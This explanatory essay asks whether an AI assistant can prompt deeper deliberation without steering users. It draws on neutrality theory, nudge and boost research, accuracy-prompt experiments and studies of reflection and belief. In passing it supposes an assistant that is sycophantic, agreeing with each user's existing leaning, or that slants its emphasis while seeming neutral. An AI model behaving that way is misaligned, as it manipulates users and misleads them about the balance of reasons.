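# Can an AI assistant prompt deeper deliberation without steering the user's conclusion?

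## Depth of thought, direction of opinion and what neutrality means

People bring decisions as well as tasks to AI assistants, which are chatbots that run on large language models. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) uses a typical case to introduce an experiment on chatbots and values. Someone has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner would rather stay. The person asks an assistant what to do. The assistant could answer, or it could try to help the person think and leave the answer open.

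An assistant helping someone decide whether to move for a job might remind them to take an evening before replying to the employer, ask how their partner's days would change after the move, or point out that rents in the new city are a fifth higher. Any of these could make the person think harder, but any could also steer their conclusion. The question about the partner and the rent figure bring the drawbacks of moving to mind, whereas asking where the person hopes to be in ten years would probably bring out the case for going. Even the reminder may not be neutral, because the offer could lapse while the person thinks it over, and they would then stay by default.

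Depth of deliberation means how many relevant considerations a person weighs, and how carefully, before settling on a view. Steering means moving a person toward one conclusion by something other than the balance of reasons and evidence. Either can happen without the other. Suppose someone is deciding whether to move to another city for a job. If an assistant mentions rent and they work out a budget for the first time, they have deliberated more deeply, and may change their mind without being steered. If the assistant keeps using the word "opportunity", they may lean toward moving without weighing any new consideration. An assistant that asks ten searching questions, all about the person's partner, probably deepens their deliberation and steers them at the same time.

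### Verdict, emphasis and outcome

Neutrality can also mean several things. An assistant is neutral in verdict if it recommends no answer. It is neutral in emphasis if it does not favour one side in what it asks about, mentions or dwells on. It is neutral in outcome if the people who used it do not move, on average, toward one side more than a comparison group does. A careful reader can look for a verdict or a lopsided emphasis in the transcript of one conversation, but checking the outcome takes an experiment with many people.

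An assistant can easily avoid recommending a decision but still emphasise one side. As Rahman and colleagues point out, a conversation about the job may leave the choice to the user and still spend most of its length on career prospects, or on the relationship. An assistant's recommendation and emphasis can even favour opposite decisions. The experiment in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses eight dilemmas with four advisor replies to each, one for every pairing of a recommended decision with an emphasised value. A "matched" reply defends its recommendation with the value that supports it. A "crossed" reply emphasises the value that supports the other decision, as an assistant would if it recommended taking the job but talked mainly about commitment to one's partner.

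Political philosophers have long discussed the gap between emphasis and outcome in debating whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* distinguishes neutrality of intentions, of treatment and of effects. In one of its examples, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want softball and a handful want cricket. The authority treats both groups equally, but the effects are very unequal, because the cricketers can't raise enough players for a game and so gain almost nothing. Conversely, a tax of 15% on the goods that one way of life needs and 25% on those of its rival is unequal treatment even if nobody changes allegiance because of it. Treatment corresponds roughly to what an assistant emphasises, and effects to the conclusions its users reach.

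For Patten, good intentions are not enough to make a policy neutral. A government might establish a church purely to strengthen its own authority, with no opinion on whether the religion is true, and most people would still call the policy non-neutral. Similarly, a developer who wants no particular outcome may still build an assistant that favours careers over partners.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside. Patten does so because almost no policy would meet that standard, since even basic liberties put dull and unpopular ways of living at a disadvantage. This reason applies only partly to assistants. A one-sided effect does not prove that an assistant did anything wrong, but it is a good reason to investigate when one assistant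 talks to millions of people.

### Three assistants on a scale from 0 to 10

Suppose a large group of people face the job decision, and each rates their leaning from 0 (certainly stay) to 10 (certainly go). Half start at 3 and half at 7, so the mean is 5 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 2. Three such groups then each talk with a different assistant.

| Assistant | Users who began at 3 | Users who began at 7 | Average individual movement | Mean afterwards | Standard deviation afterwards |
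|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The average size of the change is one point in every group, but only B shifts the mean. A draws opinions together around the old mean, and C drives them apart. A researcher who recorded only how much people changed would rate the three assistants as equally influential. B also narrows the spread as much as A does, which is one reason to report the mean and the spread separately.

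A and C both have neutrality of outcome, but either could still be steering. A may have given each side the best argument that side had missed, or it may have urged everyone to compromise. Compromise is also a position, as Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) say of moderate political views in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. C may have helped people find firmer reasons for what they already cared about, or it may have agreed with whatever each user was already inclined to do, which AI researchers call sycophancy. In that case it would have pushed users in opposite directions, and those pushes would cancel out in the mean.

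B moved opinion, but it may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the people at 3 believed that higher rent would cancel out the whole pay rise, while the people at 7 had worked out that it wouldn't. B gives everyone the correct figures. Those at 3 move up two points, and those at 7 stay where they are because they learn nothing new. Opinion shifted because one side's view rested on a mistake, and an assistant that withheld the figures to keep the mean at 5 would have left half its users misinformed.

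But B could produce exactly the same scores by praising the career and never mentioning the partner. The people at 7, already convinced by the career, would stay there, and the others would move toward them. To tell whether B was honest or slanted, someone has to read what it wrote, check whether it was true, and notice what it left out. Equal space for both sides is not a safe substitute. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting opposing views equally can mislead people about how credible each view is.

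Real studies also need a better baseline than the starting scores, because people's answers vary when they are asked the same question twice, and ten minutes of thought may change them even without an assistant. Researchers therefore assign people at random to either the assistant or a control group, so that the groups differ only by chance and the assistant. If the control group moves from 5 to 5.4 while B's users reach 6, the directional shift is 0.6 points, not 1. Comparing B's users with people who did nothing measures B's whole effect. To measure only what the conversation added, researchers can compare them with people who read the same facts on a page.

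Because studies use different scales, researchers often divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation of the measure to get an effect size, written d. If the control group stays at a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 2, B's one-point shift is a d of 0.5. A study needs about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.5, and about 1,570 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a d of 0.1. A small study that finds no shift therefore does not show that an assistant is neutral in outcome.

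### The argument that no presentation is neutral

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the nudge in 2008, deny that anyone can present a choice without favouring a side. If they are right, even a careful assistant will favour one side in its emphasis, contrary to what the discussion so far has suggested. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or changing incentives much. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2024) quotes Thaler and Sunstein's stock example, that putting fruit at eye level is a nudge but banning junk food is not.

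Thaler and Sunstein imagine Carolyn, who runs the cafeterias of a large school system and knows that children tend to take whatever they notice first. She could arrange the food for health, for profit or at random. She could also try to reproduce what the children would pick on their own, but what they pick depends on the arrangement. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that since every layout influences the children, Carolyn may as well choose the one that leaves them best off. An assistant is in much the same position. If it lists considerations, it has to put one first and stop somewhere. If it offers nothing, the person goes on with whatever was already foremost in their mind.

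Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, accept only part of Thaler and Sunstein's argument. They agree that context inevitably influences choices, but consider this trivial. Nudging is not inevitable, they argue, and neither is paternalism, since Carolyn could just maximise profit. Critics of nudging add that an influence somebody designed differs morally from one that nobody thought about. Ivanković and Moles reply that this difference almost disappears once the person in charge can reliably predict the effects of each arrangement, including the existing one. In their example, a later manager, James, inherits a layout that untrained staff put together by accident. He knows how it will affect customers and leaves it alone. They consider him as responsible for the result as Carolyn was for hers. If they are right, a developer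 who has measured that an assistant's ordinary wording tilts people toward distant jobs cannot defend the tilt by saying that nobody intended it.

Some arrangements are still less slanted than others. Fisher and colleagues, writing about AI and politics, argue that full neutrality is impossible. For instance, declining to act tends to favour the stronger side, and because a language model's replies vary by chance, a model that is balanced on average may still be biased in a particular reply. They nevertheless think neutrality is worth approximating and propose eight techniques for doing so. In support, they quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Citing Raz is awkward, though, because Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, reads him as arguing that a state can neither achieve nor approximate neutrality.

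We can see that neutrality comes in degrees without relying on Raz's authority. An assistant that raises three serious considerations for going and three for staying leans less than one that raises five for going and one for staying, even if nobody can say exactly what would count as no lean at all. A developer can also shuffle the order of considerations so that neither side benefits across all users from coming first, though each user still sees them in some order.

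### Working on how people decide

Another reply is to leave the display alone and help people resist its influence. The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell objected to Thaler and Sunstein that context sways people only as long as they let it, and that asking them for reasons can weaken the effect of describing the same option as a gain or as a loss. Ivanković and Moles do not dispute this finding but doubt how widely it applies. In their version of the cafeteria, posters and staff urge students to reflect on what they eat. A senior called Jeff does so for a while, until exams and friends occupy him and he pays less attention to the prompts. Nobody can reflect on everything, which is a serious problem for prompts about lunch but probably a smaller one for a person deciding whether to move city.

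Asking for reasons is close to debiasing, a family of techniques meant to reduce known errors in reasoning. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) use the word broadly, for changes to either the decision maker or the decision's surroundings. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, limit it to methods that work in the decision maker's own mind, such as training, warnings and feedback. The most common thinking strategy in the training they reviewed was to have people argue against their first belief. Their review covers 100 experiments and excludes decisions in which the best option depends on personal preferences. Debiasing needs a standard for what counts as an error. An assistant can help our job-seeker correct a mistake about the rent, but there is no such standard for how much a partner's wishes should count against a salary.

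Boosts require less agreement about the right answer. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) define them as interventions that target people's competences rather than their immediate behaviour. In a medical example from Herzog and Hertwig, 10% of a clinic's patients have sepsis. Certain symptoms appear in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. Most people find it hard to say how likely a patient with the symptoms is to have sepsis, so the boost teaches them to picture 100 patients. Ten have sepsis, and 8 of those show the symptoms, as do 9 of the other 90, so the chance is 8 out of 17, or 47%. The method is the same whether the answer is high or low, and people can use it on other problems. In one study that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe, people who had learned it from a computer tutorial performed just as well 15 weeks later.

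By Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's practical test, an intervention was probably a nudge if behaviour reverts once it stops, and more likely a boost if the change persists. They add that a boost must be open about its aim and needs the person's cooperation, so anyone who dislikes the aim can decline. Reminders are harder to classify. Sunstein counts them as "educative nudges", which Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say largely overlap with short-term boosts because both fix one local problem and require a little motivation and skill.

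A boost can still aim at a particular outcome. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff sketch one meant to make people save more, which would teach them simple money rules and help them feel connected to their future selves. Prompts to reflect can also serve a chosen end. Herzog and Hertwig describe an experiment in which researchers wanted people to choose sustainable meals from an imaginary delivery service. The researchers first asked some participants whether they would pledge to eat more sustainably, then showed them the greenest order already selected. This combination raised participants' intention to choose sustainable food more than any other intervention in the experiment.

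## Reminders about accuracy on social media

An accuracy prompt is about the smallest reminder to think that researchers have tested. An experimenter asks people whether one headline is accurate, then shows them a set of unrelated news headlines and records which they would share. The prompt recommends nothing and contains no facts about the later headlines. If the first headline has no political content, the prompt also doesn't draw extra attention to the left or the right. It does favour accuracy over other considerations, such as whether a post is funny or will please one's friends. Its inventors defend this by arguing that most people already want to share only accurate news and lose sight of that while scrolling.

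### Why people share what they don't believe

In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) considered three explanations for why people share false news. People may be confused about what is true, care more about their party than about the truth, or care about the truth but not have it in mind. In the first study, about 1,000 Americans saw 36 real headlines from social media. Half were true and half were false; half favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. Some participants, chosen at random, judged whether each headline was accurate, and the others said whether they would consider sharing it.

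Participants rated true headlines accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but were willing to share them only 6 points more often. They were 10 points more likely to rate a headline accurate if it suited their party, and 19 points more likely to be willing to share it. For example, 51% of Republicans said they would consider sharing a false headline about the arrest of more than 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests, though only 16% rated it accurate.

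Confusion can't explain a gap like that. A preference for party over truth could, but when the researchers asked people how important it was to share only accurate content, the most common answer was "extremely important". The accuracy prompt let them decide between the two remaining explanations. A reminder about accuracy should change nothing if people knowingly put their party first, but should make what they share more accurate if they had merely forgotten about accuracy.

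The researchers tested this in their third and fourth studies, with 727 and 780 participants. Those in the treatment group first rated the accuracy of one non-partisan headline, supposedly to help prepare another study, and then everyone said how likely they were to share each of 24 headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompt lowered willingness to share false headlines by 0.055 in one study and 0.058 in the other. Willingness to share true headlines barely changed. A fifth study, with 1,268 people matched to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, produced a similar result. In that study, some participants instead rated how funny the first headline was, which had no effect on what they shared, so the effect depends on asking about accuracy.

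Pennycook and colleagues argue that the prompt works by drawing people's attention to accuracy, not by changing their beliefs or values. Prompted participants did not rate accuracy as more important afterwards than unprompted participants did. The prompt also reduced sharing most for the headlines that other people had judged least plausible, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.71 across the three studies. This is what one would expect if people were applying knowledge they already had.

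A sixth study, with 710 people, estimated how much each of the three explanations contributed to the sharing of false headlines. One group judged each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it. This group shared false headlines about 51% less than the control group, a drop the researchers attributed to inattention. The remaining sharing, as a percentage of the control group's total, was 33% by people who thought the headline was true and 16% by people who had just called it false. The 51% may be too high an estimate of inattention. People who have just marked a headline as inaccurate may be embarrassed to say they would share it, and this social pressure could reduce sharing even among people who had not overlooked accuracy.

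For the field experiment, Pennycook and colleagues privately messaged 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers consider highly untrustworthy. The message asked how accurate they thought one non-political headline was. The researchers randomised the date of the message so they could compare users who had just received it with users still waiting. They then scored the news sites that users linked to over the next 24 hours, using fact-checkers' trustworthiness ratings from 0 to 1. The average score before the message was 0.34, and the message raised it by 0.007, or about 2%. The rise was nearly 5% when they estimated it only for days on which a user would have tweeted. The improvement appeared in retweets without comment, which take little thought, but not in posts that users had written or added a comment to. The effect per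 person is tiny, but the researchers could not tell who had opened the message.

### Pooled results and a replication

Successful experiments are more likely to be published than failed ones. To avoid this bias, Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, combined all 20 relevant experiments that their group had run between 2017 and 2020, published or not, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share false headlines was 0.341 without a prompt and 0.309 with one. For true headlines the figures were 0.396 and 0.404, a difference that could easily be chance. Pennycook and Rand call the gap between true and false "sharing discernment" and estimate that prompts increased it by 72%. The percentage is large mainly because the gap was only 0.053 to begin with; it grew by 0.038.

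An outside team found a smaller effect. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions*, repeated a 2020 experiment by Pennycook's group on headlines about COVID-19, as part of a US-funded programme that checks social science findings. Under the programme's rules, they first recruited 701 people, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original. They found no effect (p = 0.67, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about two times in three), so the rules called for more participants. With 1,583 in all, the prompt improved discernment, but by about half as much as in the original experiment.

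A team that looks at its data twice has two chances of a lucky result, and one way to allow for this is to halve the usual p value threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. The second p value was 0.017, which still passes, but a slightly different version of the same analysis gave 0.026, which just fails. A more awkward discrepancy is that the prompt made people more willing to share true headlines in the original COVID-19 experiment, but less willing to share false ones in the replication. Roozenbeek and van der Linden point out that Pennycook's group had predicted a drop in the sharing of false headlines when they registered the original study, and that the published article left this prediction out. Most of the other experiments do show such a drop.

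### How long a reminder lasts

Roozenbeek and van der Linden also checked whether the prompt's effect faded as people worked through 30 headlines, and found weak evidence that it did (p = 0.052). Pennycook and Rand found similar evidence (p = 0.062) in the eight experiments where they knew the order of the headlines. The prompt increased discernment by 0.065 over the first four headlines and by 0.045 over the rest. So the effect probably weakens early and then lasts for the rest of a survey, which takes minutes.

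Two much larger experiments covered days and weeks. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) describes one that researchers at Meta ran on 33 million Facebook users. Over three weeks, accuracy reminders replaced about three ordinary adverts per person in the treatment group. Among users who had shared misinformation in the week before the experiment, the first reminder cut the chance of sharing any in the following hour by 2.6%. The researchers detected no difference over the full three weeks.

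On Twitter, an academic team showed users about three reminder adverts a day for at least eight days, rotating 50 different videos so that people would not tune them out. In three experiments with 75,763 users who had recently shared dubious content, those assigned to see the adverts shared 3.7% less of it than the control group. Only about 60% of them saw any of the adverts, and the estimated reduction for those who did was 6.3%. The effect did not fade during the campaign. A fourth experiment, on 81,290 less active users who had not recently shared such content, found no effect, and with all four pooled the effect was under 1% and indistinguishable from zero. Lin and Pennycook argue that the fourth group should be analysed separately, since a reminder can't reduce sharing among people who weren't going to share such content anyway. The Facebook data support this argument, because users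 there with no recent history of sharing misinformation did not respond either.

These reductions are smaller than the 9% to 10% typical of surveys. Lin and Pennycook offer several reasons, including that many users scroll past adverts and that automated ratings of misinformation are rough. The effect is short-lived, which suggests, by Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's practical test, that accuracy prompts are nudges rather than boosts. They seem to direct people's attention for a while without making them better judges of news.

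### Separating better judgement from greater caution

An accuracy prompt may reduce false sharing by making people warier of sharing anything, rather than by improving their thinking. For this reason, Pennycook and Rand use the gap between true and false sharing as their main measure. Signal detection theory separates judgement from caution more cleanly than this gap does.

Suppose every headline gives a reader some sense of how fit it is to share. True headlines score higher on average, but the scores for true and false headlines form two overlapping bell curves, and the reader shares whatever lies above a personal threshold. Let H be the share of true headlines that the reader passes on and F the share of false ones. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 40% becomes -0.25. Two formulas then describe the reader:

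d' = z(H) - z(F)

c = -[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Discrimination, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It measures how well the reader tells true from false, and is different from the effect size d. Caution, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. It is 0 for a reader who leans neither way and positive for one who is reluctant to share.

| | True shared (H) | False shared (F) | d' | c |
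|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any prompt | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| After a prompt that improves judgement | 65% | 35% | 0.77 | 0 |
| After a prompt that makes people wary | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Both prompts reduce the sharing of false headlines, the second more than the first. But the second reduces the sharing of true headlines as much as false ones, so only the first helps readers tell true from false.

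The gap between H and F leads to the same conclusion here (20 points, then 30, then 20), but it can mislead when people share very little. A reader who shares 20% of true headlines and 9% of false ones has a d' of 0.50, almost the same as that of the reader in the first row, although the gap is only 11 points. If the first reader began sharing at these lower rates, the smaller gap would make their judgement look worse when they had only become more reluctant to share.

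Accuracy prompts usually reduce sharing of false headlines and leave sharing of true ones about the same. This pattern mostly reflects better discrimination (d'), with a little added caution (c). If readers went from sharing 40% of true and 34% of false headlines to 40% and 31%, d' would rise from 0.16 to 0.24 and c from 0.33 to 0.37. In the field experiments, users on both platforms kept sharing other posts at about the same rate, which suggests that reminders don't reduce sharing in general. On Twitter, however, the fraction of retweets that were low quality did not change significantly, so the evidence there for better judgement is weaker than the drop in low-quality posts suggests.

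To test for political neutrality, a researcher can calculate d' and c separately for headlines that favour the left and headlines that favour the right. A prompt might, for example, leave readers sharing 60% of true and 40% of false left-leaning headlines, but lower those rates to 50% and 30% for right-leaning ones. Readers would be no better at telling true from false for either group, but they would share fewer of the right's true stories as well as fewer of its false ones. That would be steering, and an average across all headlines could hide it.

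### Whether the prompt works less well on conservatives

Roozenbeek and van der Linden found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in the prompt's effect (p = 0.283). The effect was significant among Democrats (p = 0.016) but not among Republicans (p = 0.315). However, the sample had fewer than half as many Republicans as Democrats, so an effect of the same size would have been harder to detect among Republicans. In Pennycook and Rand's pooled data, the prompt worked less well on Republicans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but the more representative samples showed no significant difference between the parties.

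In 2022 a group led by the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden wrote to the journal *Psychological Science* that accuracy prompts had "little to no effect" on Republicans. The two camps then agreed to analyse the same data together, in what psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. Martel and colleagues (2024) report the results, from 21 experiments with 27,828 people, in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*. They ran 70 versions of the analysis, varying how they measured partisanship, whom they excluded and which kind of prompt they counted.

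Prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 versions, but in half of them the effect was significantly weaker than among Democrats or liberals. This difference appeared for the single-headline prompt, which one of the teams had named in advance as a critical test. *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides* (Fleischman, 2024) reports that sharing of misinformation fell by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats, depending on the analysis. Pennycook told Fleischman that the teams never agreed on whether the difference was real.

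The evidence does not support the claim that accuracy prompts have little to no effect on Republicans, but a modest difference between the parties is quite likely, at least for the single-headline prompt. The later Twitter experiments found no significant party difference, though one would be hard to detect when the effect itself was only 3.7%. Pennycook and Rand found that the prompt improved discernment more for headlines that suited the reader's own party, which is some evidence against the more worrying possibility that people take a reminder about accuracy as licence to dismiss the other side's news.

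### How a neutral prompt can favour one party

A prompt can help one party's message more than the other's even if it has exactly the same effect on everyone's judgement. Suppose supporters of a North party and a South party each see 100 headlines that favour their own side, and that 20 of the North headlines and 60 of the South headlines are false. Without the prompt, every reader shares 60% of the true headlines they see and 40% of the false ones. With it, they share 65% and 35%. Each North supporter then shares 59 headlines instead of 56, while each South supporter shares 47 instead of 48.

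| | True headlines | False headlines | Shared before | Shared after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North party | 80 | 20 | 48 true + 8 false = 56 | 52 true + 7 false = 59 |
| South party | 40 | 60 | 24 true + 24 false = 48 | 26 true + 21 false = 47 |

Discrimination between true and false posts rises from 0.51 to 0.77 in both parties and caution stays at 0, yet North's supporters share three more posts and South's share one fewer. In Patten's terms, the treatment is neutral but has unequal effects, as with the field that softball players could use and cricketers couldn't. South's supporters have no obvious complaint, because the posts they stopped sharing were false and they now share more of their true ones. To equalise the totals, the prompt's designer would have to help one side spread false posts.

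There is evidence of this imbalance. Conservatives in Pennycook and Rand's control groups were worse than liberals at sharing true headlines over false ones. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* applied signal detection to accuracy judgements and found a higher d' among Democrats, even on a politically balanced set of headlines. Their advantage was largest on headlines that favoured Republicans. For the 2021 Twitter experiment, researchers picked users who had shared right-leaning sites. Nearly half of the news links these users had shared before the message led to sites that publish false or misleading content. Lin and Pennycook recommend aiming reminders at people who have recently shared misinformation, but concede that this may be seen as discriminatory.

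All of this assumes that somebody has sorted true from false fairly. Survey experimenters can choose headlines that fact-checkers have examined and balance them between the parties. The 2021 Twitter experiment instead scored the quality of whole websites, giving the *New York Times* 0.93, Fox News 0.39 and Breitbart 0.16. A user who replaced a Breitbart link with one from the *New York Times* raised the average quality score whether the Breitbart story was false or merely conservative. The message shifted sharing toward higher-scoring sites, but the scores alone can't show how much of that shift was away from falsehood and how much was away from conservative content. They also don't show whether anyone's political opinions changed, since people can stop sharing a story about migrants and keep the same views on immigration.

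The uneven distribution of falsehoods may also help explain the party difference itself. Pennycook and Rand stress that a prompt can only work on people who have some ability to recognize false headlines. If the falsehoods that circulate among conservatives are ones conservatives find believable, a reminder will have less effect on them, even if they care about accuracy as much as liberals do. They will consider whether the story is true, decide that it is, and share it.

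## Instructions to think harder, consider the opposite or explain a policy

An accuracy prompt reminds people to aim for accuracy but doesn't tell them how to think. An assistant could go further and tell a user to go over the decision again carefully, argue the other side, or explain step by step how the plan would work. None of these instructions recommends an answer, but psychologists have linked each of them to a predictable shift in opinion. Thinking harder supposedly weakens religious belief and conservatism, arguing the other side weakens the person's initial belief, and explaining a policy moves people toward the political centre.

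### Thinking harder and belief in God

In *Analytic Thinking Promotes Religious Disbelief*, Gervais and Norenzayan (2012) started from the theory that religious belief draws on quick intuitions, such as the feeling that things in nature exist for a purpose, so people who stop to analyse their intuitions should believe less. They gave 179 Canadian students three puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who solved more of the puzzles tended to be less religious, with correlations between -0.15 and -0.22 depending on the measure of belief.

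Four experiments then tested whether analytic thinking causes disbelief. In one, 26 students looked at pictures of Rodin's statue *The Thinker* and 31 looked at pictures of an ancient Greek discus thrower. The first group rated their belief in God at 41 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the second group rated theirs at 62 (d of about 0.6). Belief was also lower among people who had unscrambled sentences containing words like "ponder" and "rational", and among people who read the questionnaire in a hard-to-read font (d between 0.31 and 0.44).

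Two teams later repeated the statue experiment with far more people. Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues (2017), in *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)*, tested 941 people at three American colleges and online, with the original pictures and instructions. Those who saw *The Thinker* believed slightly more than the others (d = 0.07). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from a drop in belief of 0.12 to a rise of 0.25. A drop of 0.12 is about 4 or 5 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 20 points in the original. The participants also answered a question about a gambler's dice, and their answers showed the effect that earlier research predicted, so they were evidently paying attention. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, by Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, describes the other replication,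 one of 21 in the paper. It had 531 participants and also found a tiny, non-significant difference in the opposite direction from the original.

In their reply, *Analytic atheism revisited*, Gervais and Norenzayan (2018) wrote that they no longer had confidence in the statue finding and called the replication record of similar experiments "shaky at best". They pointed out that the correlation from their first study had held up. *Atheists and Agnostics Are More Reflective than Religious Believers* reviews 35 studies with over 15,000 participants and counts only two notable exceptions.

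The size of that correlation makes the original result hard to believe. Sanchez and colleagues cite a pooled estimate of -0.18 and generously assume that it arises entirely because reflection lowers belief. Raising someone's analytic thinking by one standard deviation would then lower their belief by 0.18 standard deviations. For a picture of a statue to lower belief by 0.6 standard deviations, it would have to raise analytic thinking by more than three, enough to move an average person into roughly the top one in 2,000.

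The pictures probably don't make anyone think harder. Gervais and Norenzayan had checked them in a pilot test with 40 people, but in a later test with 247 people, which Sanchez and colleagues cite, they made no difference to scores on puzzles like the bat and ball. The scrambled sentences (846 people) and the awkward font (7,367 people) made no difference either. So the replications are good evidence that looking at *The Thinker* has little or no effect on belief in God, but they give almost no evidence about what happens to belief when people do think harder.

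Ghasemi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective thinking predicts disbelief in God across 19 countries*, tried another simple prompt by putting the puzzles before the question about God. Among 7,771 students, belief averaged 50.4 for those who had just done the puzzles and 51.6 for the rest. The data fit anything from a drop of 3 points to a rise of just over half a point, which rules out a large effect. Here too, nobody knows whether doing three puzzles made the students more reflective.

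### Which prompts increase reflection

An online experiment with 3,667 British adults compared eight ways of getting people to reflect. Everyone answered five reasoning questions, three of them puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Those given no prompt to reflect got 2.24 right on average.

| What participants did | Effect on correct answers (d) |
|---|---|
| Took a training exercise on three common errors, with explanations | 0.58 |
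| Took a shorter version without the explanations | 0.31 |
| Explained each answer in a sentence or more | 0.19 |
| Earned 20p for each correct answer | 0.18 |
| Waited 10 or 20 seconds before answering (two versions) | None detected |
| Read an instruction to rely on reason and not emotion | None detected |
| Wrote about a time when careful reasoning had paid off | None detected |

The prompts that failed are the ones an assistant could most easily copy. People who read the instruction to rely on reason later reported doing so more than the control group did, but they did not answer more questions correctly. If an assistant tells its users to think, they might likewise report that it made them do so even when it didn't.

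In the longer training, people answered three questions that most get wrong, received an explanation of each mistake, and wrote four sentences on what they had learned. The training may have succeeded partly because the test also consisted of problems with one right answer. Depth of deliberation also includes how many considerations a person weighs, which such problems don't measure. Someone deciding whether to move for a job may not face a tempting wrong answer, but may still have thought too little about their partner's wishes.

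Making people think less was easier. A limit of five seconds per question increased intuitive but wrong answers (d = 0.35), as did a limit of ten seconds (d = 0.28). Many experiments on intuition compare hurried people with people who have to wait, and attribute the difference to the waiting. In this experiment the difference came from the hurry, because making people wait did not improve their answers. Other participants gave a rushed answer first and then had time to revise it. Their second answers were better than their first, but no better than those of people who were never rushed. A developer who tests an assistant against hurried users could make the same mistake, and conclude that it deepens thought when it only gives people the time they would normally take.

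Even the best of these techniques would probably have a small effect on religious belief. If the training raises analytic thinking by 0.58 standard deviations, and each of those standard deviations lowers belief by 0.18 standard deviations, belief should fall by about 0.1 standard deviations, or 4 points on a 100-point scale. An experiment would need well over a thousand people in each group to detect that reliably, and the original statue experiment had 57 people in total.

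### Low effort and conservatism

Eidelman, Crandall and colleagues (2012), in *Low-Effort Thought Promotes Political Conservatism*, made a similar claim about politics. In one of their studies, bar customers with more alcohol in their blood expressed more conservative views, even after the researchers adjusted for sex, education and political identification. In other studies, people also leaned more conservative when they answered under time pressure or while doing a second task. Eidelman suggested in the University of Arkansas' *Using Less Effort to Think, Opinions Lean More Conservative* that conservatism may be "our default ideology", but added that the team was not saying conservatives think lightly.

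If this is right, an assistant that gets people to think harder might make them more liberal. But the experiments mostly reduced how much people thought, and getting them to think more than usual could have a different effect. The bar study also found only a correlation, and heavier drinkers may differ from lighter ones in ways the researchers didn't measure.

*An attempt to clarify the link between cognitive style and political ideology* describes a follow-up with 104 Turkish students. The original experiment with a second task had 38 participants. In the follow-up, some students had to remember strings like "ig4j6sf" while they read and judged news articles. They were slightly more liberal than the others about prisons and slightly less conservative about an internet censorship law. Both differences were the reverse of the prediction, but they could easily be due to chance. The researchers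 had not checked whether the memory task changed how the students thought, and it may have been too hard, since almost nobody remembered the strings exactly. The replication failed, but it is too weak to do much to settle the question.

Much stronger evidence comes from a test of nearly the opposite claim. Other psychologists had reported that mental load makes conservatives more liberal, because they attach less value to loyalty, authority and sanctity when they are distracted. Yılmaz, İşler and Doğruyol tested this in *Are we at all liberal at heart?*, using time pressure in a sample of 3,275 people. The time pressure changed how people thought, as intended, but their moral values stayed the same. A Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, found strong evidence against one. Because the time pressure worked and the sample was large enough to detect a small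 shift, this is evidence of no effect and not just a failure to find one. However, the study tested moral values under pressure, not party politics or the effect of extra reflection.

In a Turkish experiment, participants who received brief training in analytic thinking gave more liberal answers on a number of specific issues, but their long-term political attitudes did not change. Thinking harder may still tilt people's answers in a liberal direction on questions that are new to them, but there is little sign that it shifts views they have held for years.

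### Considering the opposite

"Be fair" is a more specific instruction than "think harder", but it still doesn't tell people what to do. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared it with a more concrete instruction, to consider the opposite. They recruited students who supported or opposed the death penalty and described two studies to them, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Earlier research had shown that people given such mixed evidence usually judge the study on their own side to be better designed, and afterwards say they hold their original view more strongly.

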